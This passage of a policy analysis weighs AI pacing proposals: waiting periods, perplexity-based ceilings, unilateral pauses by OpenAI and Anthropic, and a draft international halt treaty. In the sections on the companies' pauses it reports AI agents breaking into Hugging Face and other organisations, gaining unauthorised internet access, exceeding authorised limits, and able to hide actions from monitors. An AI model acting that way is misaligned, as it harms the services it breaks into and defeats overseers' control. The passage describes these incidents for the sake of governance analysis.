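The waiting period is the most original of these. Amodei compares it to a "control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that keeps the reaction from running away (quoted in Gupta, *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model*). If each model helps to build the next, a 60-day wait allows at most six generations a year, and a 90-day wait at most four. If AI could build its successor in a week, the rule would cut the number of generations from about 50 a year to five or fewer. It would therefore slow progress only a little at level 2 of the capability ladder, where a new generation takes many months of human work, and a great deal at level 3, where the danger is greater.

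The waiting period limits how often AI can improve itself but not how much it improves each time. Because only a "much more capable" model triggers the wait, a developer could also avoid it by making a series of small improvements. To prevent this, the agency would have to measure progress since the last waiting period rather than since the last model. Anthropic's own 14-day version is an early trial of the idea.

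### Why he rejects a full stop

Amodei rejects a complete halt to AI development because of authoritarian rivals, the technology's benefits and his belief that people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe safe development was impossible.

Earlier in 2026 he had argued at more length that stopping was not feasible. He said the recipe for powerful AI was so simple that the technology almost emerged by itself from enough data and computing power. If the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on, and he saw no way to enforce an agreement on them. At the time he also used this argument against any substantial slowdown. He has since changed his mind about slowing down, so he needs to explain why China would not overtake a slower America.

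Amodei's reason is that the United States has a lead and can protect it. He would combine domestic rules with controls on chip exports, limits on China's remote access to data centres, and measures against theft and unauthorised distillation. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he says the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to 12 months, but he hopes to gain a year or two. American pacing alone can provide that much time only if the controls slow China considerably. Otherwise he needs China's cooperation, which is the last step of his September plan and the one he treats most cautiously.

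Mowshowitz, who would go much further than Amodei, doubts that the Chinese threat is such a strong objection. In his response to the second essay, he argues that America's lead is larger than Amodei allows and that there are ways to manage the risk. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. If Amodei would, he disagrees with advocates of a halt only about whether they can get one. If he would not, his case has to rest on the benefits of AI and on his belief that people can build it safely. Mowshowitz finds no argument for that belief in the essay, and no explanation of how Anthropic would discover that the belief was wrong and that it was time to stop.

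### A shared ceiling based on perplexity

A threshold rule needs something to measure. Amodei leaves the choice of what to measure to an agency, but Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a measure on 22 November in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

A language model works through a text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. For a text of N tokens,

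log-perplexity = −(1/N) × [log p(token 1) + log p(token 2) + … + log p(token N)],

where each p depends on all the tokens before it. A model that predicted every token with certainty would score 0, so lower is better. Raising *e* to the power of the score gives the perplexity itself, which is roughly the number of equally likely options between which the model is still undecided. The middle columns of the table convert OpenAI's figures on the assumption that it uses natural logarithms.

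| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Equally likely options | What OpenAI reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | 37% | 2.7 | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 | 40% | 2.5 | GPT-4: productive step-by-step reasoning |
| below 0.80 | over 45% | under 2.2 | New abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | 47% | 2.1 | "Groundbreaking" results on open mathematical problems |
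| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | 2.0 | Expected: further transformative abilities |

The steps look tiny compared with the changes in ability that came with them. Pachocki concedes that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which score, but he thinks the score does predict that new ones will appear. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematical problems for over a year. When it moved to a model with a score of about 0.76, the model began solving one after another. Pachocki bases his warning that AI could outpace the work on monitoring it as soon as 2027 on this experience. A similar run of discoveries could occur in pretraining research, and better pretraining would produce models that were even better at that research.

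He therefore wants developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, that none of them will cross until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete, agreed milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Developers would then set another limit and another milestone. Because the limit rises as safety research succeeds, every company that wants to go on has a reason to help solve the monitoring problem.

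Pachocki acknowledges four weaknesses of perplexity. Laboratories use different test texts and training data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about, and it does not measure progress made after pretraining. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, because no model could predict every token of a real text.

Comparison seems the easiest difficulty to deal with. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz reports that Microsoft has already published a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to the score for the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The two scores are comparable because Microsoft divides text into tokens in the same way and OpenAI let it use the same test text. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, suggests that other laboratories could report their scores per byte instead of per token.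 They would still need a common text. OpenAI's scores come from its own internal code, which it will not share with every rival, and laboratories could train on any text they had all seen. An independent body would probably have to keep the text and run the test.

Progress after pretraining is a more serious problem. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 scored little better on perplexity than GPT-4, though OpenAI released it almost three years later. In that time, OpenAI's models learned to reason at length and became far more useful, almost entirely through later stages of training. A perplexity ceiling set just below GPT-4's score might have allowed nearly all of this progress. A limit would need to combine perplexity with tests of the finished model, as Pachocki intends, but those tests bring back the problem of choosing which abilities to test.

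The unknown minimum also makes it hard to choose a number. If the lowest possible score is 0.6, going from 0.80 to 0.70 removes half of the error that a better model could still avoid. If it is 0.3, the same step removes only a fifth. The same drop in score may therefore reflect very different gains in ability. Pachocki expects small improvements to matter more as models approach the minimum.

Two people at METR support the general direction. Ajeya Cotra calls perplexity a natural metric for many kinds of limit. A colleague, writing in a personal capacity, considers it a much better basis for limits than computing power, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently, which a cap on computing power would not cover.

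### What OpenAI's leaders added

On 30 November, the day of Amodei's second essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, issued a joint statement that adopts Pachocki's idea and goes further. Besides safeguards at each capability threshold, OpenAI now proposes limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become. The limits would apply even to a perfectly aligned system, because people might be unable to control something far beyond their understanding. They could loosen as safety techniques improved and people became more capable. Under Amodei's law, by contrast, a developer that kept meeting the safety standards could continue development indefinitely.

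Altman and Brockman want passing the first threshold to depend on how well people can monitor a model. To explain why common standards are needed, they cite OpenAI's experience in September, when it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models without knowing whether other laboratories worked to comparable standards. They say the pause put OpenAI at a real competitive disadvantage.

But they do not say who would enforce the standards. Neither Amodei nor OpenAI has given numbers. Amodei has named a kind of enforcer, while OpenAI has named only a measure. An agency could combine the two plans by setting limits partly in terms of perplexity, though Anthropic has so far published no scores of its own. Mowshowitz thinks securities law may be part of the explanation, because Anthropic is in a quiet period until 14 December, following its stock-market listing.

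### Who would write the rules

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's law has met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. One common charge is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, who says that rules only firms with many lawyers can follow would let incumbents shut out newcomers. He adds that Amodei devotes pages to aligning AI but none to aligning the officials who would hold a kill switch over it. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto) reports a similar complaint from the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, which described the September plan as an attempt to hold China back with "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

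Parts of the proposal fit this charge badly. Smaller companies would be exempt. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could be stricter. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by carelessness, even if they followed every rule. A company that only wanted protection would more likely ask for a single federal law that overrode the states and shielded it from lawsuits. The waiting period would also fall hardest on the company that had automated the largest share of its research, which may well be Anthropic.

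Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". A rule that slows every developer equally tends to preserve their current ranking, which benefits the leading companies. A newcomer that reached the frontier would face audits, evaluators and waiting periods that the leaders had not faced when they got there. This advantage is also why the leaders might accept such a rule, so it would be hard to remove without losing their support.

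Le Pogam's worry about the regulator is harder to answer. The power to stop a particular company's training run is easy to abuse, and a federal agency would probably face pressure from the president. Amodei wants the authorities to follow clear procedures, which would help only if courts can act within weeks. Even so, the danger of capture seems to be a reason to draft the law carefully rather than do without one. Without a law, the incumbents write the rules anyway, as OpenAI did when it wrote all of the framework that governed Astra.

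### Whether the limits would come in time

A capability test can come too late, because developers often learn what a model can do only after they have built it, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes. It can also miss the danger. Pachocki does not know which abilities will appear between perplexity scores of 0.68 and 0.70, and says that OpenAI may not be testing for them today. Perplexity has an advantage over a list of dangerous abilities because a developer can watch the score fall during training and stop at an agreed value without knowing what lies beyond it.

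That works only if there is an agreed value. Do Rosario notes that Pachocki gave neither a first limit nor a date, and IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) adds that he did not say how to measure the milestone or who would verify it. The obvious candidate is 0.70, the start of the range in which he expects new abilities. OpenAI already has a model at about 0.76. Most of the improvement from GPT-4's 0.91 seems to have come in 2026, so at the same rate 0.70 could be months away. Agreeing quickly on a rough limit may be more useful than agreeing on a precise one after someone has passed it.

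Some critics think no threshold would be enough. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) cites safety experts who think Amodei's proposed law would fail to stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to outlaw superintelligence, wants to ban any AI too powerful for people to control. Supporters of pacing can reply that a threshold becomes a ban if nobody can meet its conditions. For example, if developers had to show they could monitor a more capable model before building it, a developer that never managed to do so could not go ahead. This holds only if the conditions are demanding and someone other than the developer decides whether it has met them.

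### Who judges the safeguards

Under OpenAI's framework, the company that wants to release a model also decides whether its safeguards are sufficient. Amodei thinks this is inadequate because a single company that ignores the rules could endanger the public. He wants compliance to be compulsory, as it is for aircraft and medicines.

Moving the decision outside the company doesn't settle everything. Mowshowitz welcomes independent audits of risk reports but asks who would audit them and who would decide what they must contain. He cannot see how to specify a report that a determined company could not game. As an example he cites Anthropic, which wrote one safety framework to satisfy a Californian law and keeps another as its real policy. All the major laboratories already test their models before release, so a duty to test changes little unless a bad result has consequences. Evaluators inside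 the companies could catch some of this. According to Mowshowitz, though, they are not getting the full access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. (How well outsiders can check compliance is a subject of its own.)

The power to block a model would supply the missing consequence, but it depends on Congress more than any other part of the plan does, and Amodei does not expect Congress to act quickly. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, thinks the new Democratic majorities could pass a bill but the White House may not welcome it.

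Amodei says companies should agree on voluntary standards in the meantime. Altman has suggested discussing perplexity limits under the White House accord of September, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*, but that accord is not legally enforceable. Anthropic describes its own measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. It told investors in its share prospectus, as quoted by Mowshowitz, that its call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". Until a law passes, each company that reaches a threshold will decide for itself whether to stop, while watching what its rivals do.

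## The case for holding back alone

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped part of their work in the second half of 2026, without assurance that the other would do the same. This kind of restraint needs no law or treaty, so a company worried about its next model can begin at once. The result depends on whether its rivals follow its example or overtake it.

### Reasons to stop first

A developer's simplest reason to stop is to avoid causing a catastrophe itself. Anthropic and OpenAI both accept this in principle. Amodei has promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. OpenAI wrote on 30 November that it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future. Neither company makes an exception for cases where rivals carry on, but neither specifies what evidence would trigger its promise.

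The usual objection is that someone else will then cause the catastrophe. RogerDearnaley illustrates this with hypothetical numbers in a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). If AI has an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds it quickly, and a 60% chance when a rival does, Anthropic would lower the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points by stopping alone.

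This calculation leaves out the chance that rivals follow. If a joint slowdown raised the chance of success to 95%, stopping would be the better choice whenever rivals were more than 57% likely to join. It also relies on a company's own judgment of how safe it is. If every company thinks it is 20 points safer than all the others, they will all carry on, though at most one can be right. If they are equally careful, a company that lets a rival go first loses nothing in safety, and it gains from any chance that the rival slows down too.

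A pause can also change what the rival wants to do. In a trust dilemma, stopping first removes the mistrust if the rival can see the pause and expects it to last, but in a prisoner's dilemma it just lets the rival win. Lifland's hope that an American pause would show China that the United States is serious makes sense only if the situation is closer to a trust dilemma.

Amodei describes a slower way to influence rivals, which he calls a "race to the top". When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Something similar happened in September, when Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators and OpenAI made the same promise. However, admitting evaluators slows a company much less than a pause would, so this is weak evidence that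 rivals would copy a pause.

Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, and that this makes others race too. Amodei concedes that a company at the front speeds up the whole field, and that a company can still set an example through the "race to the top" without being in the lead, though less powerfully. The wish to set an example is therefore a weak reason for Anthropic to stay in front.

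### The arithmetic of a lead

A pause uses up some of the leader's lead. Call that lead L, the time a follower needs to reach the leader's present capability. If the leader works at a fraction f of its usual speed for a time t, while the follower carries on as before, then

lead afterwards = L − (1 − f) × t.

A company that is three months ahead loses about half its lead if it stops completely for six weeks. A company that is only one month ahead would end up almost two weeks behind. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The same stop would use up 12% to 23% of a company's lead over a Chinese developer that is six to 12 months behind.

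But Anthropic delayed only one training run and continued its research. Lifland reports that, in the AI Futures Project's model, this delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. In the formula, that equals working at about 94% of normal speed for six weeks. If the model is roughly right, Anthropic gave up a few days of its lead rather than half of it.

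The 14-day waiting period for new models drew less attention but may cause more delay. If Anthropic kept to it throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, the same model predicts a median delay of about two weeks to full automation of that research, and automation of nearly all white-collar work would come about four weeks later. These estimates are very uncertain, but they show why the delay from a pause depends mostly on what the company goes on doing during it, rather than on how long the pause lasts.

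### Pausing from behind

The discussion so far has been about the leading company stopping, but there is also an argument that the follower should stop. A leader hurries because a competitor is close behind. If the follower stops, the leader can work on safety for longer and still win, so the follower's pause may reduce total risk more than the leader's would.

Suppose the leading company is three months ahead and wants to keep a two-month lead. Suppose also that the first company to build superintelligence runs a 20% risk of catastrophe, reduced by two percentage points for each month it has spent on extra safety work.

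| What happens | Extra safety work by the winner | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| The follower races, and the leader spends one month of its lead | 1 month | 18% |
| The leader stops for six months, and the follower overtakes it without extra safety work | None | 20% |
| The follower stops for six months, and the leader stops for seven | 7 months | 6% |

The leader's six-month stop achieves nothing here because it hands victory to a careless rival. The follower's stop removes two-thirds of the risk.

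The follower also has to want to stop. Suppose it values a catastrophe at 0 and its own victory at 1. If it has a 5% chance of winning by racing, it should stop as long as it values the leader's victory at more than about 0.25. That threshold rises to 0.58 at a 20% chance of winning and 0.77 at a 50% chance. A follower that is sure to lose should stop even if it values the leader's victory very little, because racing would add danger without giving it any chance of winning.

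The argument needs several conditions, and the present situation meets few of them:

- The follower must have little chance of winning. American companies a few months apart do not fit this. A Chinese developer a year behind might, but Beijing may put a low value on an American victory.
- Second place must be worth little. At present it is worth a great deal, since several companies sell successful models. OpenAI says it wants a market in which many companies can succeed.
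- No other rival can be close behind, or the leader will hurry because of that one. With five developers, all four followers would have to stop.
- The leader must be able to see that the follower has stopped, and find out quickly if it starts again.
- The leader must spend the time on safety. If it carries on at full speed, its lead grows and the risk stays where it was.

The extra time must also be useful, and if alignment takes years of research, each extra month may remove far less than two points. AI progress might also come in jumps, and then a follower could win from well behind and neither side could plan around a steady lead. Pausing from behind seems better suited to a late stage, when one developer is clearly going to win, than to the companies of 2026. It would also leave that developer with even less competition, which gives a follower that fears concentrated power another reason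 not to pause.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face the month before and, as Fortune (2026) reported, into four other services that the company did not name. OpenAI also cited Astra's possible Critical rating in cybersecurity and rapid progress in its internal research. For two weeks, it stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model learns from scores on its own attempts. OpenAI spent the time attacking its own research environments to find weaknesses and extending its monitoring.

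OpenAI restarted smaller training runs but kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Other research and product work continued throughout. OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*.

The September pause was broader. On 20 September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and stopped letting them use tools internally. Customers could apparently keep using the models already on sale.

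OpenAI ended that pause after 11 days, resuming reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports. It disclosed this only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For three weeks, a rival considering a matching pause had no public way of knowing that OpenAI had resumed.

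The 11-day pause seems to have been useful. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and the agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them move between systems and reach the live internet. The company says it repaired these flaws before training resumed. It found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors. A company that had kept training would have left the flaws open to the models it was trying to contain, so even a short pause by one company can remove a real danger.

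Outsiders could confirm only part of this. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling AI systems, had reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot earlier in the year. They reported on 22 October that agents could have used one weakness to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

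OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* dates the decision to 28 September and attributes it to safety concerns among the company's researchers. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The decision held back a product rather than research, and training of frontier models resumed three days later. Because the tests were internal, the public has to rely on OpenAI and press reports to judge how serious the problem was.

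### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic delayed pretraining from November to January. Amodei says the company wanted better alignment, and better protection for its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), before it trained the next generation. The delay did not follow an incident. Amodei may extend it if he is not satisfied by January, according to Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

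Meanwhile, Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Diario TI adds that more than 100 others will follow, including leaders of capabilities work, and that the company has fixed over 18,000 internal security problems. These transfers may slow Anthropic more than the later training date, because they take people away from making models more capable.

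Anthropic has held back releases before. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, before Claude was on the market, and the commercial race began anyway.

According to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, Anthropic held back its Mythos model for four months in 2026, and Amodei cited that decision when he defended the company's record in October. In a post quoted by Tech Trenches, a newsletter critical of Anthropic, he wrote that the delay probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Despite the restriction, an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*.

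Anthropic said in August that it had no plans to release a stronger model known as "Model 2". By the end of November it had also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Tech Trenches describes this as a hold on some newer models until Anthropic's filters against misuse improve. Anthropic had released updated versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, so the hold did not interrupt sales.

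Holding back a release keeps a model away from criminals, but the company can still use the model to build the next one. An analyst quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) warned in August that Anthropic would probably reach artificial general intelligence first if everyone else slowed down and it did not pause internally. A delayed release therefore does little against the danger of AI that speeds up its own development. OpenAI's September pause and Anthropic's 14-day rule are more relevant to that danger because they restrict what a company does with its own models.

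### What rivals and investors did

No company clearly paused because another had. In the summer, Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations and suspended its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. But it had just found that its own models had broken into three organisations, so it had reasons unrelated to OpenAI's example. On 22 September, two days into OpenAI's second pause, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI had not yet announced that pause, so the release does not show that Anthropic chose to take advantage of it.

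When Amodei announced Anthropic's delay on 30 November, OpenAI did not announce one of its own. RogerDearnaley thinks OpenAI had already slowed down by about as much that autumn. If so, Anthropic lost less ground to its nearest competitor than the arithmetic suggests. But OpenAI's pauses in August and September total 25 days of partial stoppage, compared with at least 42 days for Anthropic.

Amodei speaks of "costly delays", and OpenAI makes the same complaint, but neither has said how much a delay costs. Current revenue cannot be used to estimate the cost, because it comes from models that remain on sale when training is delayed. Delaying the start of a model's training from November to January can reduce income only from the date customers would otherwise have had the model.

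Share prices are not much better evidence of whether investors punish restraint. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to $106.45 on the day of Amodei's essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But the index provider MSCI added the company to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, which forced index funds to buy the shares. Tech Trenches points out that this makes it impossible to say how much of the rise was due to the essay.

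Investors had also known about the delay for weeks. In its prospectus of 26 October, Anthropic said that it had put off pretraining a new model "for more than a month", and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce revenue. The offer price in November would already have reflected this. The rise on 30 November may partly reflect how investors received the essay, but it cannot measure what the delay cost. It does suggest that a listed company can announce a six-week delay without frightening its shareholders, though they might react differently to a delay of six months.

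### The pledge Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pausing if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, whatever competitors did. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

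The policy replaces the pledge with a roadmap of safety goals that Anthropic calls nonbinding, regular risk reports, and outside expert review in some cases. Even a risk report with bad findings does not block anything by itself. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a critical chronology, describes the change as the last step in a gradual retreat. It notes that SaferAI, which grades developers' risk management, lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024, when the policy replaced some numerical limits with more qualitative ones, and to 1.7 a year later. Anthropic raised $30 billion in the month it dropped the pledge, which makes a financial motive plausible but does not establish one.

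In June, Anthropic restated in *When AI builds itself* that it would pause if its frontier competitors verifiably did the same. Tech Trenches mocked this as a promise Anthropic would never have to keep, because some competitor would always refuse. The November delay went further than the June position required, since no competitor had verifiably paused. But Anthropic chose the length of the delay and can end it whenever it is satisfied.

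Dropping the pledge can be defended as honest. If Anthropic would have broken it under pressure, saying so beforehand was better than letting governments and employees rely on it. The change is still the clearest evidence about how durable unilateral restraint is. An open-ended commitment from one of the most safety-minded companies lasted less than two and a half years, and the company withdrew it before it had led to a long pause. The pauses that did happen lasted days or weeks, which the companies could tolerate.

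### Whether anyone can see a pause

Tech Trenches mainly complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. Anthropic also decides for itself which research counts as safety work under the 14-day rule. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suspects that Anthropic may have finished one round of pretraining and moved on to later stages, as it would have done anyway. Another replies that a fake pause would be a serious scandal and that an employee would probably expose it.

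The prospectus is some evidence that the delay is real, because a company that misleads investors risks being sued. Tech Trenches accepts for this reason that Anthropic moved something. But a prospectus cannot show how much capability work continued. METR's stay at Anthropic ended on 29 October, so METR could not confirm that no training run began in November.

Anthropic answers that outsiders should be able to check. Amodei says that embedded evaluators have begun work there, and that an evaluator could judge whether a particular use of a new model counts as safety research. This would address much of the complaint if the evaluators could see the training schedule and publish their findings, but Mowshowitz reports that they do not yet have the full access the company promised.

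Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) after the summer's pauses that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". Amodei made a similar point in the essay in which he announced the delay, writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

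## The case for a binding international halt

A developer that pauses alone can sustain the pause only until a rival catches up. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If China stopped too, developers elsewhere would probably need a couple of years to catch up. They think making superintelligence safe could take decades, so they want an agreement that binds every country where somebody could build it.

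The paper comes from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. The team thinks that superintelligence built in the near future would probably cause human extinction, but it argues that even a 10% chance would be enough to justify a halt, because governments already demand strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely, for example in the nuclear industry. People who doubt that AI could escape control might still support a halt to prevent misuse, mass unemployment or a breakdown of nuclear deterrence.

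Much of the preparation for a halt has to happen before most governments want one. The longer AI chips spread around the world, the harder they will be to find, and governments that come to see AI as decisive may also build secret data centres. Nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. Once a dangerous model exists, a ban on training is no longer enough, because governments would also have to control what people run on their chips.

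### Four scenarios

The same team set out the alternatives in a research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which lists about 400 open questions under four scenarios.

| Scenario | What happens | What it depends on | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Governments build the means to stop dangerous AI worldwide, then use them for years or decades | Leaders who agree about the risk; chips that governments can find and control | Little political will; slower benefits; no plan yet for what follows |
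| US National Project | The American government takes charge of development and races for a decisive advantage | A lasting lead; strong security; AI that stays under control as it improves itself | War, theft, loss of control, abuse of power |
| Light-Touch | Private companies lead, with little government intervention | Fairly easy alignment; defences that keep pace with new weapons | Racing between companies; dangerous models in many hands |
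| Threat of Sabotage | States keep AI weak by threatening to disrupt each other's projects | States that can detect and stop a project before it succeeds | Escalation; uncertain stability |

The team rates the risk of losing control as low for a halt, medium under the threat of sabotage and high in the other two scenarios. It rates the risk of war as low for a halt, medium for Light-Touch and high for the other two. A halt does less well on the risk of locking in a bad regime, which the team rates as medium. These ratings are the team's judgments, and they seem to describe a halt that works. If a secret project defeated the halt, the result could be as dangerous as a race.

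*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* gives the most detail on how a national project could fail. The United States would have to keep its lead, keep dangerous models away from terrorists, avoid war, find enough computing power, align its systems, turn them into a decisive advantage and then use that advantage without anyone seizing power. If each of these had an independent 80% chance of success, the project would succeed about one time in five. A halt also requires several things to go right, but the paper doesn't list the ways a halt could fail in the same way.

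Light-Touch is roughly the present situation. The team doubts it can last, because governments will probably intervene once private companies can build systems that affect national security. Intervention seems more plausible since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, although the American government has so far responded with a voluntary accord.

MIRI asks governments to build an *Off Switch* rather than stop AI today. The switch would consist of the laws, institutions and technical controls that would let them halt dangerous AI quickly if they decided to. This is easier to support than a halt, because a government can want the ability to shut down a rogue system or a terrorist's project without believing that superintelligence would kill everyone. The response could range from shutting down one project to a moratorium lasting decades. Someone would still have to decide when to use the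 switch, at the risk of an expensive false alarm or a halt that comes too late to help.

Under the agenda's staged halt, governments would first deal with any immediate emergency, then impose a pause of months or years and use that time to build a lasting moratorium. If the United States had a large enough lead, it might pause first to gain time for talks and show that it was serious. Lifland prefers a similar course. If its lead were small, the United States would have to stop at the same time as China.

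Some of the early work would be useful in any scenario. A government trying to win a race would also protect its models from theft, control chip exports and find out what other countries could do. A president could therefore begin much of the preparation before deciding whether to pursue a halt, but rivals might see the same measures as preparation for a race.

### What the draft agreement would ban

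Scher and colleagues have written a draft treaty that shows what a full halt would require. It limits the number of calculations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP):

- Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, nobody could train a new model.
- Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a developer would need approval and would train under supervision.
- Below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, anyone could train freely.

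The upper limit on training is low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about four times as much computing power to train. The bill in Congress that would stop further training of large systems sets its threshold at 10<sup>25</sup> operations, ten times the treaty's limit. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because better algorithms would get more out of the same computing power by the time a treaty took effect. People could keep using existing models.

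Members would also register and consolidate their AI chips. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips, and governments would track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. If each H100 does about 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second, 16 of them would take a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. An unregistered group of that size could therefore do some training that needs approval, but only a very patient owner could use it for a banned run. (How inspectors would check the larger sites is a separate subject.)

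The two-year figure holds only if algorithms do not improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it would take a little over four years for a model small enough to need no approval to match one that the treaty bans today. If algorithms now improve three times as fast, the upper end of Cotra's estimate for Anthropic, it would take about 17 months. Individual discoveries can also bring sudden jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress.

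The draft therefore also restricts research, which is its most controversial part. It would prohibit work that leads toward superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. Safe, specialised systems such as self-driving cars would remain legal. Scher and colleagues say they dislike this restriction but see no alternative, because progress in algorithms would otherwise defeat the limits on computing power. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden work, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. Developers training medium-sized models would have to use approved methods, since a new method would be evidence of forbidden research.

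This part of the draft may already be out of date. It assumes people do the research and that the halt begins before AI can automate much of it. By August 2026, Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development. Interviews with researchers would miss work done by AI agents, and a ban on new training would leave those agents running. Scher and colleagues recognise that once AI can do a substantial part of AI research, a treaty must also control how people use existing models, and that this would be more intrusive. The draft best suits level 1 of the capability ladder. At level 2, governments would need to add rules on the use of the best models inside laboratories.

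### Enforcement and countries that stay out

An Executive Council would govern the agreement. The United States and China would be its first members, and other powerful states could join later. A technical body would coordinate inspections, and the US and Chinese governments could also gather their own intelligence. Scher and colleagues prefer a small council because it could change the rules quickly as the technology changed.

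If a member openly broke the agreement, the others would start with diplomatic pressure, visa bans and economic sanctions. If these failed, they could disrupt the offending project by other means. This power overlaps with the threat of sabotage, but members would have agreed beforehand on what counts as a violation, so the state under attack would have less reason to mistake enforcement for the start of a war.

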